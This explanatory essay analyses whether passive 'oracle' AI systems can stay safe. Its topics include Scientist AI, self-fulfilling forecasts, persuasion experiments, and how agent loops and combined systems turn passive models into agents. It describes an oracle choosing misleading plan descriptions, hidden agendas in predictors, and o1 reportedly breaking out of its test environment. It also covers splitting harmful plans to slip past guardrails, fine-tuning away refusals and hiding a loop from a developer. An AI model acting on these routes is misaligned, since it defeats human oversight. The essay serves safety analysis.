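Karnofsky distinguished tools from agents by what they do after calculating which action would do best on some measure, given the available data. A tool explains the calculation to the user, while an agent carries out the action. Karnofsky thought programmers could separate the calculation from the action in most software, so that even a very intelligent system could run as a tool.

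Eliezer Yudkowsky, who worked at the institute Karnofsky was criticizing, answered in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012) that the explaining step is much harder than it sounds. If someone asks the chess computer Deep Blue why it recommends a pawn move, the full answer is a search through billions of sequences of moves. If an oracle recommends a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, people can't work out for themselves whether the protein will fold as predicted.

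Requiring the system to give understandable answers creates another difficulty, because it then has to predict how people will react to them. Yudkowsky repeated an example from a reader's comment. A patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease, and the system replies that the patient will certainly die soon. The patient then commits suicide, which gets rid of the disease at no cost.

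Much of the disagreement turns on whether the system scores a plan by its results or by the results of showing it to people. Let V be how well a plan does on the user's measure if people carry it out, and q the chance that they carry it out after reading the description. Karnofsky's tool ranks plans by V. A system that ranks them by q × V can gain from writing a misleading description, as these invented figures for the bank show:

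| Plan for preventing a run on the bank | V | q | q × V |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Freeze every account, described plainly | 100 | 1% | 1 |
| Guarantee every deposit, described plainly | 80 | 90% | 72 |
| Freeze every account, described as "essential maintenance" | 100 | 95% | 95 |

If the system ranks plans by V and describes them plainly, the account freeze ranks first, but the regulator rejects it and picks the guarantee. If the system ranks by q × V, the misleading description ranks first, even if the system has no hostility toward the regulator.

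Stuart Armstrong's *Tools versus agents* (2012) argues that a system that selects plans for their chance of success would favor ones that people won't want to stop until it is too late. It would never propose a plan that began with a list of murders, because people would abandon it after the first one or two. Armstrong adds that the real plan might be a long series of computer commands and emails to politicians, so the people choosing would depend heavily on the system's summary. In the comments, readers objected that he was describing a system that chooses plans based on how people will react, which Karnofsky's tool does not do.

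Karnofsky's tool avoids this problem by design, but today's chatbots are built differently. Companies train them partly on people's reactions to their answers, in the form of ratings. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* argues that training models to please people amounts to training them to "care" about the consequences of their outputs, which leads to flattery and unintended goals. LawZero is a nonprofit that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio launched in Montreal in June 2025. It started with $40 million from philanthropic backers, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* (2026).

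### How Scientist AI would produce an answer

Bengio's alternative is a system that tries to explain the world and has no preference about it. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, call it Scientist AI. In their long-term plan, it would work roughly like this:

1. The system treats what people say as evidence and not as fact. If the bank's chief executive announces that the bank is sound, the system records that the chief executive said so. The bank may really be sound, or chief executives may say this either way.
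2. A part called the world model proposes theories that could explain the data. Each theory consists of statements about causes and effects, and gets a weight that depends on how simple it is and how well it fits.
3. A second part, the inference machine, estimates the probability of a particular answer by averaging the predictions of the theories according to their weights. It is a neural network, and it can practice on artificial examples that the world model generates.
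4. The system reports the probability and keeps no memory of the question. Anyone who asks exactly the same question again gets the same answer.

Suppose the regulator asks whether a merger would cause a bank run. On a short theory, savers care only about whether the government guarantees their deposits, and the chance of a run is 1%. On a longer theory, savers also take a merger as a sign of hidden losses, and the chance is 40%.

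Each additional bit of information in a theory halves its starting weight. If the longer theory needs three more bits, it starts with an eighth of the short theory's weight. If it also fits past withdrawals four times as well, its weight rises to half that of the short theory. The short theory then has two thirds of the total and the longer one has a third, so the system reports

2/3 × 1% + 1/3 × 40% ≈ 14%

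A system that relied only on the most likely theory would have estimated 1%. The main safety benefit of averaging is that a plausible theory that predicts harm still affects the estimate, even if it isn't the most likely one.

Bengio and colleagues also want to use the system as a guardrail for AI agents. An agent proposes an action, the system estimates the chance of harm, and the action goes ahead only if that estimate is below a fixed threshold. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of an agent that wants to install a software patch. The paper treats the system as one of several controls, alongside checks that don't rely on it.

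### Which property is missing?

Scientist AI is more restricted than Aguirre's rule requires. Bengio and colleagues say that dangerous agency requires intelligence, goals, and "affordances", meaning the ability to act on the world. A brilliant person with locked-in syndrome, who can't move or speak, has almost no affordances. A chess program has a goal because it chooses moves in order to win, but a program that has only learned to predict the next word in human writing does not.

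Bengio and colleagues say that removing any one of affordances, goals and intelligence should mitigate "most categories" of loss-of-control risk. They limit both affordances and goals while pursuing intelligence, because agency comes in degrees and they want a backup. Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) describe the design in the same way in *The Scientist AI*.

Aguirre uses "passive" to describe what a system is able to do. A system that can only answer questions would count as passive whether it had strong preferences about the bank or none at all. The safe harbor treats both kinds of system alike, although the first premise is true of only one of them.

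### Evidence that a predictor has no aims

Bengio and colleagues give several reasons to expect that Scientist AI would have no hidden aims. Each properly posed question has one correct probability, given the data and the starting weights, so a perfect system could not choose an answer for its effects. Training also never rewards the system for the effects of its answers on the world. Finally, a theory containing a hidden agenda would have to be longer, which lowers its weight. Ten extra bits would cut that weight by a factor of 2¹⁰, or 1,024.

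A longer theory can overcome that last penalty by fitting the data better. If it gave each observation a 1% higher probability, it would make up the factor of 1,024 after about 700 independent observations. So the argument depends largely on another claim by Bengio and colleagues, that a hidden agenda would make a theory's predictions worse. This is plausible, since scheming uses computing power that could otherwise go into prediction, but they acknowledge that the threat needs more research.

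In his talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio argued that predictors with agency make up an exponentially small part of all possible predictors, so training is unlikely to produce one by accident. But accurate predictors are also rare among possible predictors, and training finds them because it selects for accuracy. The chance of getting an agent therefore depends on whether anything in training pushes towards agency, which is a good reason to remove rewards for real-world results.

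In June 2026 a team led by Bengio published a mathematical version of the argument, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. Its main safety theorem puts an upper limit on the chance that training selects a dangerous predictor, which depends on quantities that the team argues should be small in practice. The team lists several open tasks, including stress-testing its assumptions about language and finding an efficient way to approximate the ideal probabilities.

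LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), which announced the result, calls the framework a fundamental shift in how people develop safe AI. It may be one, but the case so far is mostly theoretical. Later that July, Nvidia donated computing resources that LawZero (2026) described as essential for training and evaluating the core components at scale.

The ideal system would also consider every theory, which a real one cannot do. Bengio and colleagues compare searching for good theories to looking for all the world's mountains with only an altimeter, with no guarantee of finding every peak. If the system had never come up with the theory about hidden losses, its honest answer to the regulator would have been 1% instead of 14%.

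Even so, this supports the first premise much better than a chatbot does, because at least someone has written down what would have to be true for it to hold. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organization, Bengio summarized the approach as "if we can bake honesty into AI, we can get safety". The theorem covers only misalignment that comes from the predictor itself, not what people do with honest answers.

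### Two accurate forecasts of a bank run

An honest answer can also change the thing it describes. For example, predicting a bank run could help cause one, because savers withdraw their money partly out of fear that other savers will.

Suppose that the regulator has promised to publish whatever forecast the system gives. Let p be the chance of a run that the system announces, and f(p) the actual chance once savers have heard the announcement. The forecast is accurate if f(p) = p. With invented figures, the effect might look like this:

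| Announced chance of a run | Actual chance after the announcement |
| --- | --- |
| 5% | 5% |
| 10% | 7% |
| 40% | 40% |
| 60% | 75% |
| 90% | 90% |

If the system announces 5%, savers relax and the chance really is 5%. If it announces 90%, they panic and the chance really is 90%. Both forecasts are accurate, and the system's choice between them largely settles whether the bank survives. (The forecast of 40% is accurate too. If the actual chance changes smoothly with the announcement, at least one accurate forecast must lie between the other two.)

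The regulator sees only one number and cannot tell that another would have been just as accurate. The second premise holds, because nothing happened until a person published the forecast, but that person did not choose between a calm week and a bank failure.

How would the system choose? Suppose that its developers reward it for accuracy using the squared error, a common way to score forecasts. The outcome counts as 1 if there is a run and 0 if there isn't, and the score is the square of the difference between the outcome and the forecast. For an accurate forecast p, the average error is

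p × (1 − p)² + (1 − p) × p² = p(1 − p)

This comes to 0.0475 for the 5% forecast and 0.09 for the 90% one. A system that minimized its error would choose the 5% forecast, which also leads to the outcome everyone wants. But if panic made a run 99% certain, the error for that forecast would be only 0.0099, and the system would choose it instead. The error is lower when the outcome is more predictable, whether or not people lose their savings.

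Bengio and colleagues recognize both problems. They note that a system that tried to maximize its long-term accuracy might find ways to make the world more predictable, and that a purely predictive system could in effect choose among self-fulfilling prophecies. Their claim that each question has one correct answer therefore doesn't cover questions about a world in which people will read the answer.

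One partial remedy is to ask for the whole table. A regulator who knew that either 5% or 90% would come true if announced could choose between them openly. Announcing 5% would then be a decision to use the forecast to calm savers, and the regulator would be answerable for it.

### Asking about a world where nobody reads the answer

A more general remedy is the counterfactual oracle. The user asks what would happen if nobody ever read the answer, for example because a machine deleted it at once. The answer then can't affect the bank, so the forecast can't be self-fulfilling.

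Stuart Armstrong and Xavier O'Rorke described a way to train a system to do this in 2017. After the system makes a forecast, a random device occasionally deletes it before anyone can read it. The developers wait for the outcome and score only the deleted forecasts. A forecast that people read earns no score, so the system gains nothing by influencing them. Bengio and colleagues would instead ask the system to estimate probabilities for a world in which its output has no influence.

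Suppose the chance of a run would be 10% if nobody read the forecast. The system forecasts 10%, the regulator publishes it, and according to the table the actual chance falls to 7%. The published forecast is slightly too high, but the system could not have produced a different one. An error this small seems acceptable if it rules out self-fulfilling forecasts.

The drawback is greater if the unread forecast is 60%, because publishing it would raise the actual chance to 75%. Someone has to decide whether to publish, and the forecast doesn't account for the effects of publishing it. Bengio and colleagues suggest that a second copy of the system could estimate whether revealing the first answer would cause harm. The regulator would then have to understand two numbers, and the second copy's answer could also influence people.

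The question must also describe a possible world. If the system's data implied that the regulator always publishes its forecasts, a world where it doesn't would have a probability of zero. Any probability conditional on that world would then be undefined, because calculating it means dividing by zero, so any answer would be as correct as any other. Bengio and colleagues want the system to reject such questions.

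If every large bank consults its own copy of the system, a forecast that assumes nobody reads *this* answer still depends on what the other copies tell their banks. Removing that dependence would mean assuming that nobody reads any copy's answer, which becomes less realistic as more people use the system.

The counterfactual method is still a strong reply to the problem of self-fulfilling forecasts. It works best for factual questions about things the answer hardly affects, such as the strength of a steel beam. It is less useful for advice, because the point of advice is to influence what people do.

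### What people do with answers

There is experimental evidence on the third premise, although it comes from systems less capable than a superhuman oracle would be. One kind of experiment measures whether AI systems can change people's minds when they try, and another measures whether people notice when an AI system gives them a wrong answer.

Francesco Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, had 900 people debate online against either another person or GPT-4. When GPT-4 had basic information about its opponent, such as age and political leaning, it was more persuasive than human debaters in 64% of the debates that had a clear winner. Without that information, it was about as persuasive as the human debaters.

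In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (2025), Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues ran a much larger test, with nearly 77,000 participants in Britain, 19 models and 707 political issues. Personalization mattered less here. Further training for persuasion increased models' persuasiveness by up to 51%, and instructions about how to argue increased it by up to 27%. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination would move opinions by about 16 points on a 100-point scale.

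The models persuaded people largely by giving them a lot of information. The methods that made the models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate, which suggests that people in a conversation can't check claims as fast as a model can make them.

Sixteen points is a large effect for a single conversation, but far short of mind control. The models had been instructed to persuade, so these experiments show what a passive system could do if it had an aim, but provide little evidence about whether it has one. A predictor that reported only probabilities would have far fewer words to persuade with.

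People also follow AI systems that make no particular effort to persuade them. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave (2026) gave 1,372 people reasoning puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. Some participants could consult a chatbot, which the researchers had secretly set to be right about some puzzles and wrong about others. In the first of three experiments, these participants' accuracy was 25 percentage points higher than that of people without a chatbot when the chatbot was right, and 15 points lower when it was wrong.

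The researchers' hidden setting therefore made a 40-point difference to people's scores. Access to the chatbot also made participants more confident, even after it had misled them. Paying them for correct answers and telling them how they had done did not remove the effect. Most adults can check these puzzles with a minute's thought, so participants deferred to the chatbot even on puzzles they could understand.

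A small trial in Pakistan suggests that bad AI advice can mislead experts too, though they may still do better than other people. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Ihsan Qazi and colleagues (2025) gave 44 doctors six written cases along with advice from a chatbot. All the doctors had taken a course on using AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. For half of them, the researchers had put errors into the advice on three of the cases. Those doctors averaged 73% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 85% for the others. With only 44 doctors, the true difference could be much larger or smaller.

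### When deferring is the sensible choice

It would be easy to blame these results on laziness, but deference to a superhuman system would often be reasonable. Suppose that the regulator is right about 70% of yes-or-no questions and the system about 99%, and that their mistakes are unrelated. They disagree when exactly one of them is right:

- The system alone is right in 0.99 × 0.30 = 29.7% of cases.
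- The regulator alone is right in 0.70 × 0.01 = 0.7% of cases.

So when the regulator and the system disagree, the system is right about 98% of the time. A regulator who wants to make good decisions should nearly always defer to the system, and the more capable it is, the less often it makes sense to overrule it. The regulator can still say no, but has no good way of telling when to do so.

If the system's mistakes are accidental, following its answers isn't so bad, because the regulator makes fewer mistakes than before, just as most people do when they follow satellite navigation. If the system has aims, its few wrong answers could be the ones that serve those aims, and the regulator would have little chance of catching them. The less people understand an answer, the more they depend on the first premise.

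Aguirre makes an objection that applies to this pair. He finds it "disingenuous" to describe a decision by a far more powerful system as advice if the people it advises cannot grasp the basis for it. He also asks, about superhuman AGI, how people can control something they "can neither understand nor predict". That question applies equally to an oracle's answers. His definition of control includes comprehensibility, but his safe harbor for passive systems would admit an oracle whose reasoning nobody can follow.

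A defender could reply that people can ask for explanations. Bengio and colleagues want users to be able to question any part of an explanation and get more detail, as scientists do when they review each other's work. But they expect the more precise answer will often be impossible to interpret fully. They compare it to a physicist's quick sense of how water will flow, which may be right even if the physicist can't put it into words. In such cases the regulator would have to choose between an answer that is easy to follow and one that is more likely to be right.

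The choice is harder when the regulator has little time. A regulator who could study the explanation for one answer a month will probably approve most answers without reading the explanations if there are 200 a day. This can happen even if nobody connects the system's answers directly to the bank's computers, which would turn the system into an agent.

### Answers that people can check

Mathematics shows that understanding isn't always necessary. In 1903 the American mathematician Frank Nelson Cole announced that

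2⁶⁷ − 1 = 193,707,721 × 761,838,257,287

He said it took him "three years of Sundays" to find these factors. Anyone who can do long multiplication can check them in an afternoon without knowing how he found them or whether he was honest.

Machine-checked proofs, which Tegmark proposed for programs that an AI writes, extend this to much harder problems. *AI and World Models* (2026) points out that if a proof is in a formal language, reliable software that involves no AI can check every step. People can then accept the result even if the proof is a million lines long, no one ever reads it, and they have good reason to distrust the system that found it.

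The checking program avoids two problems from the experiments on deference. It doesn't tire, and it applies the same standard to a superhuman system's work as to a student's, however fluent the explanation.

The check shows only whether the proof establishes the formal statement. People still have to make sure the statement means what they think it does. This is usually manageable in mathematics, because statements tend to be far shorter than proofs, but it is harder for claims about the world. *AI and World Models* notes that any proof of safety depends on a model of the world. Even if engineers have checked a proof that a bridge will stand in a certain wind, the bridge could still fall if the model of the wind is wrong.

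How many questions are like Cole's? Only a few kinds come close:

| Question | What people can check before they act | What they still take on trust |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What are the factors of this number? | Everything, by multiplying | Nothing |
| Is this theorem true? | Every step, with a proof checker | That the formal statement says what they mean |
| Does this program meet its specification? | Every step, if a proof comes with it | That the specification covers everything important |
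| Will this protein shrink a tumor? | Laboratory and clinical results, over several years | That there are no rare or slow side effects |
| How likely is a run on this bank? | The accuracy of similar forecasts in the past | This forecast |
| How should a country respond to a trade war? | Some of the facts and arguments | That another response would not have been better |
| Is this tax fair? | The facts behind the answer | The judgment itself |

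The protein example comes from Yudkowsky's reply to Karnofsky, and it belongs higher in the table than he suggested. People can't see why the sequence works, but a laboratory can make the protein and test it. Much of science and engineering can be tested in the same way, which strengthens the argument because these fields are among the most valuable uses for an oracle. But the tests take time, and a company that trusts the system may want to skip them.

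In the lower rows, people often can't check an answer even afterwards. If the regulator acts on a forecast of 10% and there is no run, the forecast may have been right, or the true chance may have been 60% and the bank was lucky. A long record helps, since a run should follow about one in ten of the 10% forecasts. But such a record is hard to build, because bank runs are rare and trade wars are rarer.

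A track record is also much better evidence about a system with no aims than about one that has them. An oracle with a hidden aim could answer 10,000 routine questions perfectly and mislead people on the one that affected its aim. So it would be very useful to know that a predictor like LawZero's has no preferences. For the questions near the bottom of the table, people have to rely on how the developers built the system, and the safe harbor for passive systems doesn't require developers to show anything about the system's aims.

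## Whether a system goes on lacking the third property

A safety case describes a system at the time the developer applies for the safe harbor. After that, users can connect the system to other software, and the developer can train it further. Aguirre concedes that avoiding the triple intersection is hard. He worries in particular about the passive pair, because it may be difficult to build an extremely general and capable system that nobody can easily make autonomous.

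Another of his footnotes suggests one reason. If a task takes 20 steps and a single bad step ruins it, a system that gets each step right 97% of the time finishes only about half the time, since 0.97²⁰ ≈ 0.54. More generally, a system that gets each step right with probability r has an even chance of finishing a task of

n = ln 0.5 / ln r

steps. That is about 23 steps at 97%, 69 at 99% and 693 at 99.9%. So a developer who only wants more accurate answers also ends up with a system that people could leave alone for much longer. The formula ignores systems that notice and repair their own mistakes, which could manage longer tasks still.

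### How a loop makes an agent

A programmer can turn a chatbot into an agent with only a short conventional program that runs it in a loop. The program sends the model a task, requests a single computer command and runs the command in the reply. It then adds the result, such as an error message, to the conversation and prompts the model for another command, until the model replies that the task is finished.

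Nobody has to retrain a model to make it part of an autonomous agent. The model still only answers questions about what to type next, and a separate program runs the commands it gives. *Notes on mini-swe-agent* (2025) describes such a program, whose core loop is 100 lines long. The program extracts the commands from the model's ordinary text, so a developer can't prevent this use by leaving out a tool-use feature.

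Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that a user could build an agent from Scientist AI, their design for a predictor with no preferences about the world. The user would repeatedly ask it what an agent would do to achieve some goal, have a program carry out the answers, and give it new observations. The combined system would then pursue the user's goal, although Scientist AI would still have no goals of its own.

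### The same model with and without a loop

Loops of this kind became widely known in the spring of 2023, when an open-source program called AutoGPT let GPT-4 search the web and write files to pursue a goal. AutoGPT often repeated the same steps without making progress.

A year later, *SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024) measured how much a loop could add on SWE-bench, a set of 2,294 real problems from 12 popular Python software packages. A model solves a problem if the package passes its tests after the model's changes. In the version without a loop, a search program found relevant files and the model wrote its fix in one go. In the two versions with a loop, the model could explore the files, edit them and run programs. All three versions used GPT-4 Turbo with the same weights, the numbers learned in training.

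| Setup | Solved, all problems | Solved, subset of 300 | Average cost per solved problem, subset |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No loop | 1.31% | 2.67% | $0.13 |
| Loop with an ordinary command line | Not reported | 11.00% | $1.46 |
| Loop with purpose-built commands | 12.47% | 18.00% | $1.67 |

Besides the loop, the model had access to more of the code and used far more computation. But how much each change contributed hardly matters for judging how passive GPT-4 Turbo is, because a user would add all three at once.

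The purpose-built commands helped because GPT-4 Turbo struggled with ordinary ones. Newer models need less help. SWE-bench now compares language models in a minimal loop, *mini swe agent*, that gives them only a command line. According to its project page, Gemini 3 Pro solved 74% of a human-checked subset of 500 problems. That subset is easier than the full set because the checkers removed unclear and unsolvable problems. Even so, a simpler loop than the one from 2024 was enough to make a much better agent.

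METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures agents by their time horizon. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that testers estimate how long each task would take a human expert, then fit a curve to the agent's chance of success at each length. The 50% time horizon is the task length, in human expert time, at which the curve crosses 50%. The agent itself may need much less time.

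In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) reports that the time horizon for software tasks rose from about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 to about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later. The second figure is very uncertain (95% confidence interval: 5.3 to 66 hours) because the tests had too few long tasks.

METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues presented the results in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). The agents did less well on tasks where success was a matter of judgment. METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), Hong tested six models on real tasks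 from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for its employees.

These weaknesses limit what the agents are good for, but an agent with poor judgment can still take many consequential steps without anyone's involvement.

### The pull toward agency

People also have reasons to add the loop. Gwern Branwen's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* argues that passive systems will lose out to agents because agents are worth more money and learn better. The essay is partly a reply to Karnofsky, who had expected advanced AI to resemble Google Maps.

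The economic argument is based on how long people take. Suppose an oracle takes one minute to answer a bank's question and an employee takes nine minutes to read the answer and act on it. An infinitely fast oracle would save only a tenth of the time, while removing the employee would make the process ten times as fast. In general, if people account for a fraction h of the time, speeding up everything else can make the process at most 1/h times as fast.

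People may also stop contributing much to the AI systems they work with. In "advanced chess", a person and a program play as a team. Grandmasters at first chose most of the moves themselves, but Gwern writes that by about 2007 the human partners' mistakes increasingly decided games.

The argument about learning is that a system learns faster if it can choose what to look at. Suppose a system has to find the temperature, between 0 and 1,000 degrees, at which an alloy melts. To find it to within about a degree, the system needs on the order of 1,000 results if other people run experiments at random temperatures, but only about ten if it chooses each temperature itself, because it can halve the range every time. Similarly, AlphaGo reached professional level by learning to predict human moves, and became superhuman by choosing its own moves in games against itself.

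Gwern adds what the essay calls a trivial proof that the best agent must be at least as good as the best passive system. An agent can always choose to only answer questions. The proof assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help. It also covers only performance, and a buyer who cares about safety may prefer a system that cannot act.

Much of what the essay counts as action happens inside the computer, such as choosing which part of a picture to examine or which examples to train on. A developer can use these methods and still sell a system that only answers questions. So the learning argument is a better reason to let systems act during training than afterwards.

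But training that rewards results can also give a system aims, which LawZero's design is meant to avoid. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the website If Anyone Builds It, argues that AI systems tend to become more driven as developers train them to be more effective. It cites a case in which OpenAI's o1 broke out of its test environment to fix broken tests.

Another reply to Gwern is that a language model gets most of its intelligence from predicting a fixed collection of text, and that training for agency adds only a little. A passive predictor could then be about as intelligent as an agent. But the contribution of agency training is growing. *METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, predicted that reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding results, would take up a sizable share of spending on computation in 2026 or 2027.

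If the thin-layer reply is right, it weakens the case for the passive safe harbor, because the more of an agent's ability comes from the passive model inside it, the less work it takes to make the agent. *llms as a planning overhang* makes the related point that passive language models are an accelerant for the agents that come after them.

The economic argument also has critics. Gwern points to a 2019 report by Eric Drexler, which argues that narrow tools will win out economically despite the benefits of agency. Some evidence from software supports this. Agentless, a system without an open-ended loop, takes a model through fixed stages of finding the faulty code, repairing it and validating the repair. Both *SWE-TRACE* (2026) and *SWE-MILE* (2026) describe its performance as competitive.

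Agentless could count as autonomous under Aguirre's definition, because it carries out a many-step task without a person. It therefore helps a defender of the safe harbor less than it first appears to, even though it is less of an agent in Gwern's sense because the programmer chose the order of the stages.

Gwern accepts that legal regulation could slow or even stop the adoption of agents, but argues that the pressure to adopt them would remain. Aguirre's liability rules are one way to counter that pressure. A company that would face strict liability for removing the employee might put up with the nine minutes. The rules would deter large companies more than hobbyists, who have little money to lose in court and may be hard to find.

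An oracle's own advice could add to the pressure to make it an agent. *Tools want to become agents* argues that when someone asks an oracle for the best plan within their resources, those resources include the oracle, so the best plan may be to use it as an agent. The person asking could reject this plan, but it might be correct.

### How weak a model is depends on how people run it

Tools can also make a weak model much stronger. On a set of short Python debugging problems, GPT-4 scored 47% by itself, while GPT-4 Turbo scored 88% in Yang and colleagues' loop. The two versions of GPT-4 differ somewhat, so the loop may not account for all of the improvement.

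Memory also affects performance, and more of it doesn't always help. On the 300 SWE-bench problems, GPT-4 Turbo solved 18% when the program shortened all but the last five results, and 15% when it kept the full history. The difference is only nine problems, but the model was the same in both cases.

A model can also do better with more computation per answer. Human experts average 70% on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science. Aguirre reports that GPT-4o scored 56%, while OpenAI's o1 and o3, which reason at length before they answer, scored 78% and 88%. OpenAI had also trained o1 and o3 to reason well, so we can't tell from these scores how much GPT-4o would have gained from extra time alone. But the training and extra time together were enough to raise scores from below the expert average to above it. Aguirre notes that the Chinese company DeepSeek got similar gains with its R1 model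 and revealed that they required no "special sauce", so other developers can probably do the same.

Repeated attempts can make up for an agent's weakness, but they are a cruder way to use computation. They help only if something can reliably pick out the correct attempt, as a test can for a computer program, so they wouldn't help much with an essay.

A rating of "below human expert level" is therefore incomplete without a list of tools, a number of attempts and a budget. A developer who tests a model once on its default settings may honestly report that it is weak, even though a customer who spends $1,000 on the same question may get a much better result. Neither appendix mentions this. The same problem arises when a developer makes a narrow product by fine-tuning a general model.

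### What counts as a modest modification?

Under Appendix C, a passive system qualifies for the safe harbor only if it stays very limited "even under modest modification". Aguirre clearly had conversion in mind, but he doesn't define "modest". A hundred lines of code that anyone can download should surely count as modest.

On that reading, hardly any general superhuman language model could qualify for the safe harbor for passive systems. A model that outperforms experts in most fields would presumably also be able to choose the right next command, so running it in a loop would make it a very good agent. The safe harbor would then exclude most of the oracles it seems intended to cover.

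Aguirre may have meant something looser, because Appendix D gives GPT-4 as an example of a system without strong autonomy, although that definition also covers systems that someone could easily make autonomous. Ten months before his essay, Yang and colleagues had put a version of GPT-4 in a loop, and it had solved 286 real software problems by itself. It failed at seven problems out of eight, so a defender could reasonably say that its autonomy was still low. But in that case GPT-4 lacks autonomy only because it is weak, and the same defense doesn't work for a superhuman system.

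A test of passivity would have to include the changes that users are likely to make:

- **Loops and tools:** testers put the model in the best agent program that is publicly available, with a command line, a web browser and perhaps a payment account, all inside a sandbox.
- **Indirect questions:** if the model refuses to act, they ask what a skilled employee would do next and have the program do that.
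- **Extra resources:** they let it keep notes, reason for longer and try again after a failure.
- **Fine-tuning:** if users can train the model further, testers train it on examples of agents at work.

The safety case should give a measure of what the system completes without help, such as a time horizon, and a limit that the measure must stay under. It should also describe how hard the testers tried, because testers who give up early could easily mistake their own lack of skill for passivity in the system.

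Test results would also go out of date when better agent programs appear, even if the model never changes. A model that performed very poorly as an agent in the 2023 version of AutoGPT might do much better in an agent program from 2026. The safe harbor would need an expiry date or regular retesting, and Appendix C includes neither.

How much a user can change depends on who has the weights. If the model runs on the developer's servers, the developer can look for signs that a user is running it in a loop, such as an account that sends a request every few seconds all night, each containing the output of the last command. The developer can then close the account. This doesn't work once people can download the weights, because they can run the loop privately. They can also fine-tune away the model's refusals.

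In his proposals for safety regulation, Aguirre writes that assessors should assume users will remove any removable guardrail from widely available models. He adds that even closed models will spread unless there is very strong assurance of their security. If the same assumption applied to the safe harbor, developers of downloadable models would have to pass the test with every refusal removed. Developers of closed models would also have to show that nobody could steal the weights.

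### Keeping the property out

One of the two technical remedies Aguirre suggests for the passive pair is to train "myopic" systems with limited planning ability. "Myopic" could mean that training rewards each answer separately and gives no credit for what happens later. This removes a reason for the system to manipulate people over the long term, but it doesn't prevent someone from running the system in a loop, since each pass requires only the next step.

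A system that couldn't plan would be much harder to convert, because choosing a good next step usually requires some idea of where it leads. It would also be much less useful. A bank regulator couldn't ask it how to wind up a failing bank, for example. But outside software might supply some of the missing ability. In a table of capabilities that AI systems still lacked, Aguirre wrote that scaffolding (software such as the loop) can strongly aid planning. He gave an 85% chance that AI would reach human-level planning by adding known techniques such as scaffolding.

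His other remedy is an oracle that avoids action-oriented questions. But users can turn almost any request for action into a request for a fact. "Move the money" becomes "Which command would an experienced bank clerk type next?" An oracle that refused all questions of this kind would also refuse a doctor who asked how other doctors would treat an infection.

Bengio and colleagues would instead use their guardrail, a second copy of Scientist AI, to block any answer whose estimated risk is above a threshold. They say the guardrail must be at least as capable as the system it guards, and that technical solutions alone are not enough.

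A loop can split a harmful plan into steps that look almost harmless. Suppose the threshold is 1% and a plan has 200 steps, each with an independent 0.1% chance of causing harm. Every step passes, but the chance that the whole plan causes harm is 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 18%. To catch this, the guardrail would have to take earlier questions into account. Scientist AI has no memory between questions, so the developer would need to keep a record of them outside it. Even then, a user could spread the steps over several accounts.

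Caps on computation don't depend on anyone recognizing a plan. Aguirre's training cap also covers later changes, because his accounting rules count the computation used for fine-tuning and, for a distilled model, the computation used to train the larger model it imitates. A developer whose model is already at the cap therefore couldn't legally strengthen it with more training, though a developer well below the cap could.

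The cap on running a model, 10²⁰ FLOP per second, leaves a lot of room for loops. Aguirre estimates that the original GPT-4 needed about 3 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second to produce text at the speed of human thought, so the cap would allow roughly 30,000 copies. The cap has more effect on systems that reason at great length. He estimates that o3 used 10²¹ to 10²² FLOP on each question in a set of puzzles that people solve in 10 to 100 seconds. A system at the cap could do that much computation in about the time a person takes to answer. A system that needed ten times as much would take ten times as long, so the cap limits a system's speed more than its eventual ability.

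Aguirre expects both caps to become harder to maintain as hardware gets cheaper, and he would let an international agency lower them as algorithms improve. The agency would have to act quickly, because by his figures a later model comparable to GPT-4 needed as little as a tenth of the computation to run.

That also weakens the hardware limits. Clusters need remote permission starting at 10¹⁸ FLOP per second, and one just below that threshold could run more than 3,000 copies of the later model. In larger clusters, the remote authority would have trouble telling an agent from a chatbot by the amount of computation, because both can use the same amount when busy.

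Some limits don't depend on the model. A bank that requires two employees to approve every large payment has the same protection whether the request comes from a customer, an oracle or a loop. The employees might approve a bad payment because the system is usually right, but nobody can remove the requirement by downloading a program. The bank could drop it, though, and would have a financial reason to, since every approval takes time.

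## Combining permitted systems into one with all three properties

A company can get all three properties by buying three permitted systems from three developers and connecting them, without changing any of the systems. Each developer may have an honest safety case, and none needs to know about the other two.

### A pension fund connects three systems

Suppose that a pension fund wants higher returns and buys the following:

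| System | What it does for the fund | What it lacks | What makes up for this |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Planner | Recommends strategies, drawing on every field that affects investments | Autonomy: it answers in general terms and refuses to write orders, emails or commands | The assistant acts on the answers |
| Assistant | Sends emails, fills in forms and passes on instructions | Superhuman capability: it is below expert level at everything | The planner works out what is worth doing |
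| Trader | Buys and sells shares better than any human | Generality: it can only place and cancel orders | The planner and the assistant cover everything else |

The assistant runs the planner in the kind of loop that turns a passive model into an agent. The planner's developer would have trouble detecting the loop because the assistant sends only about 20 questions a day, as a busy employee might.

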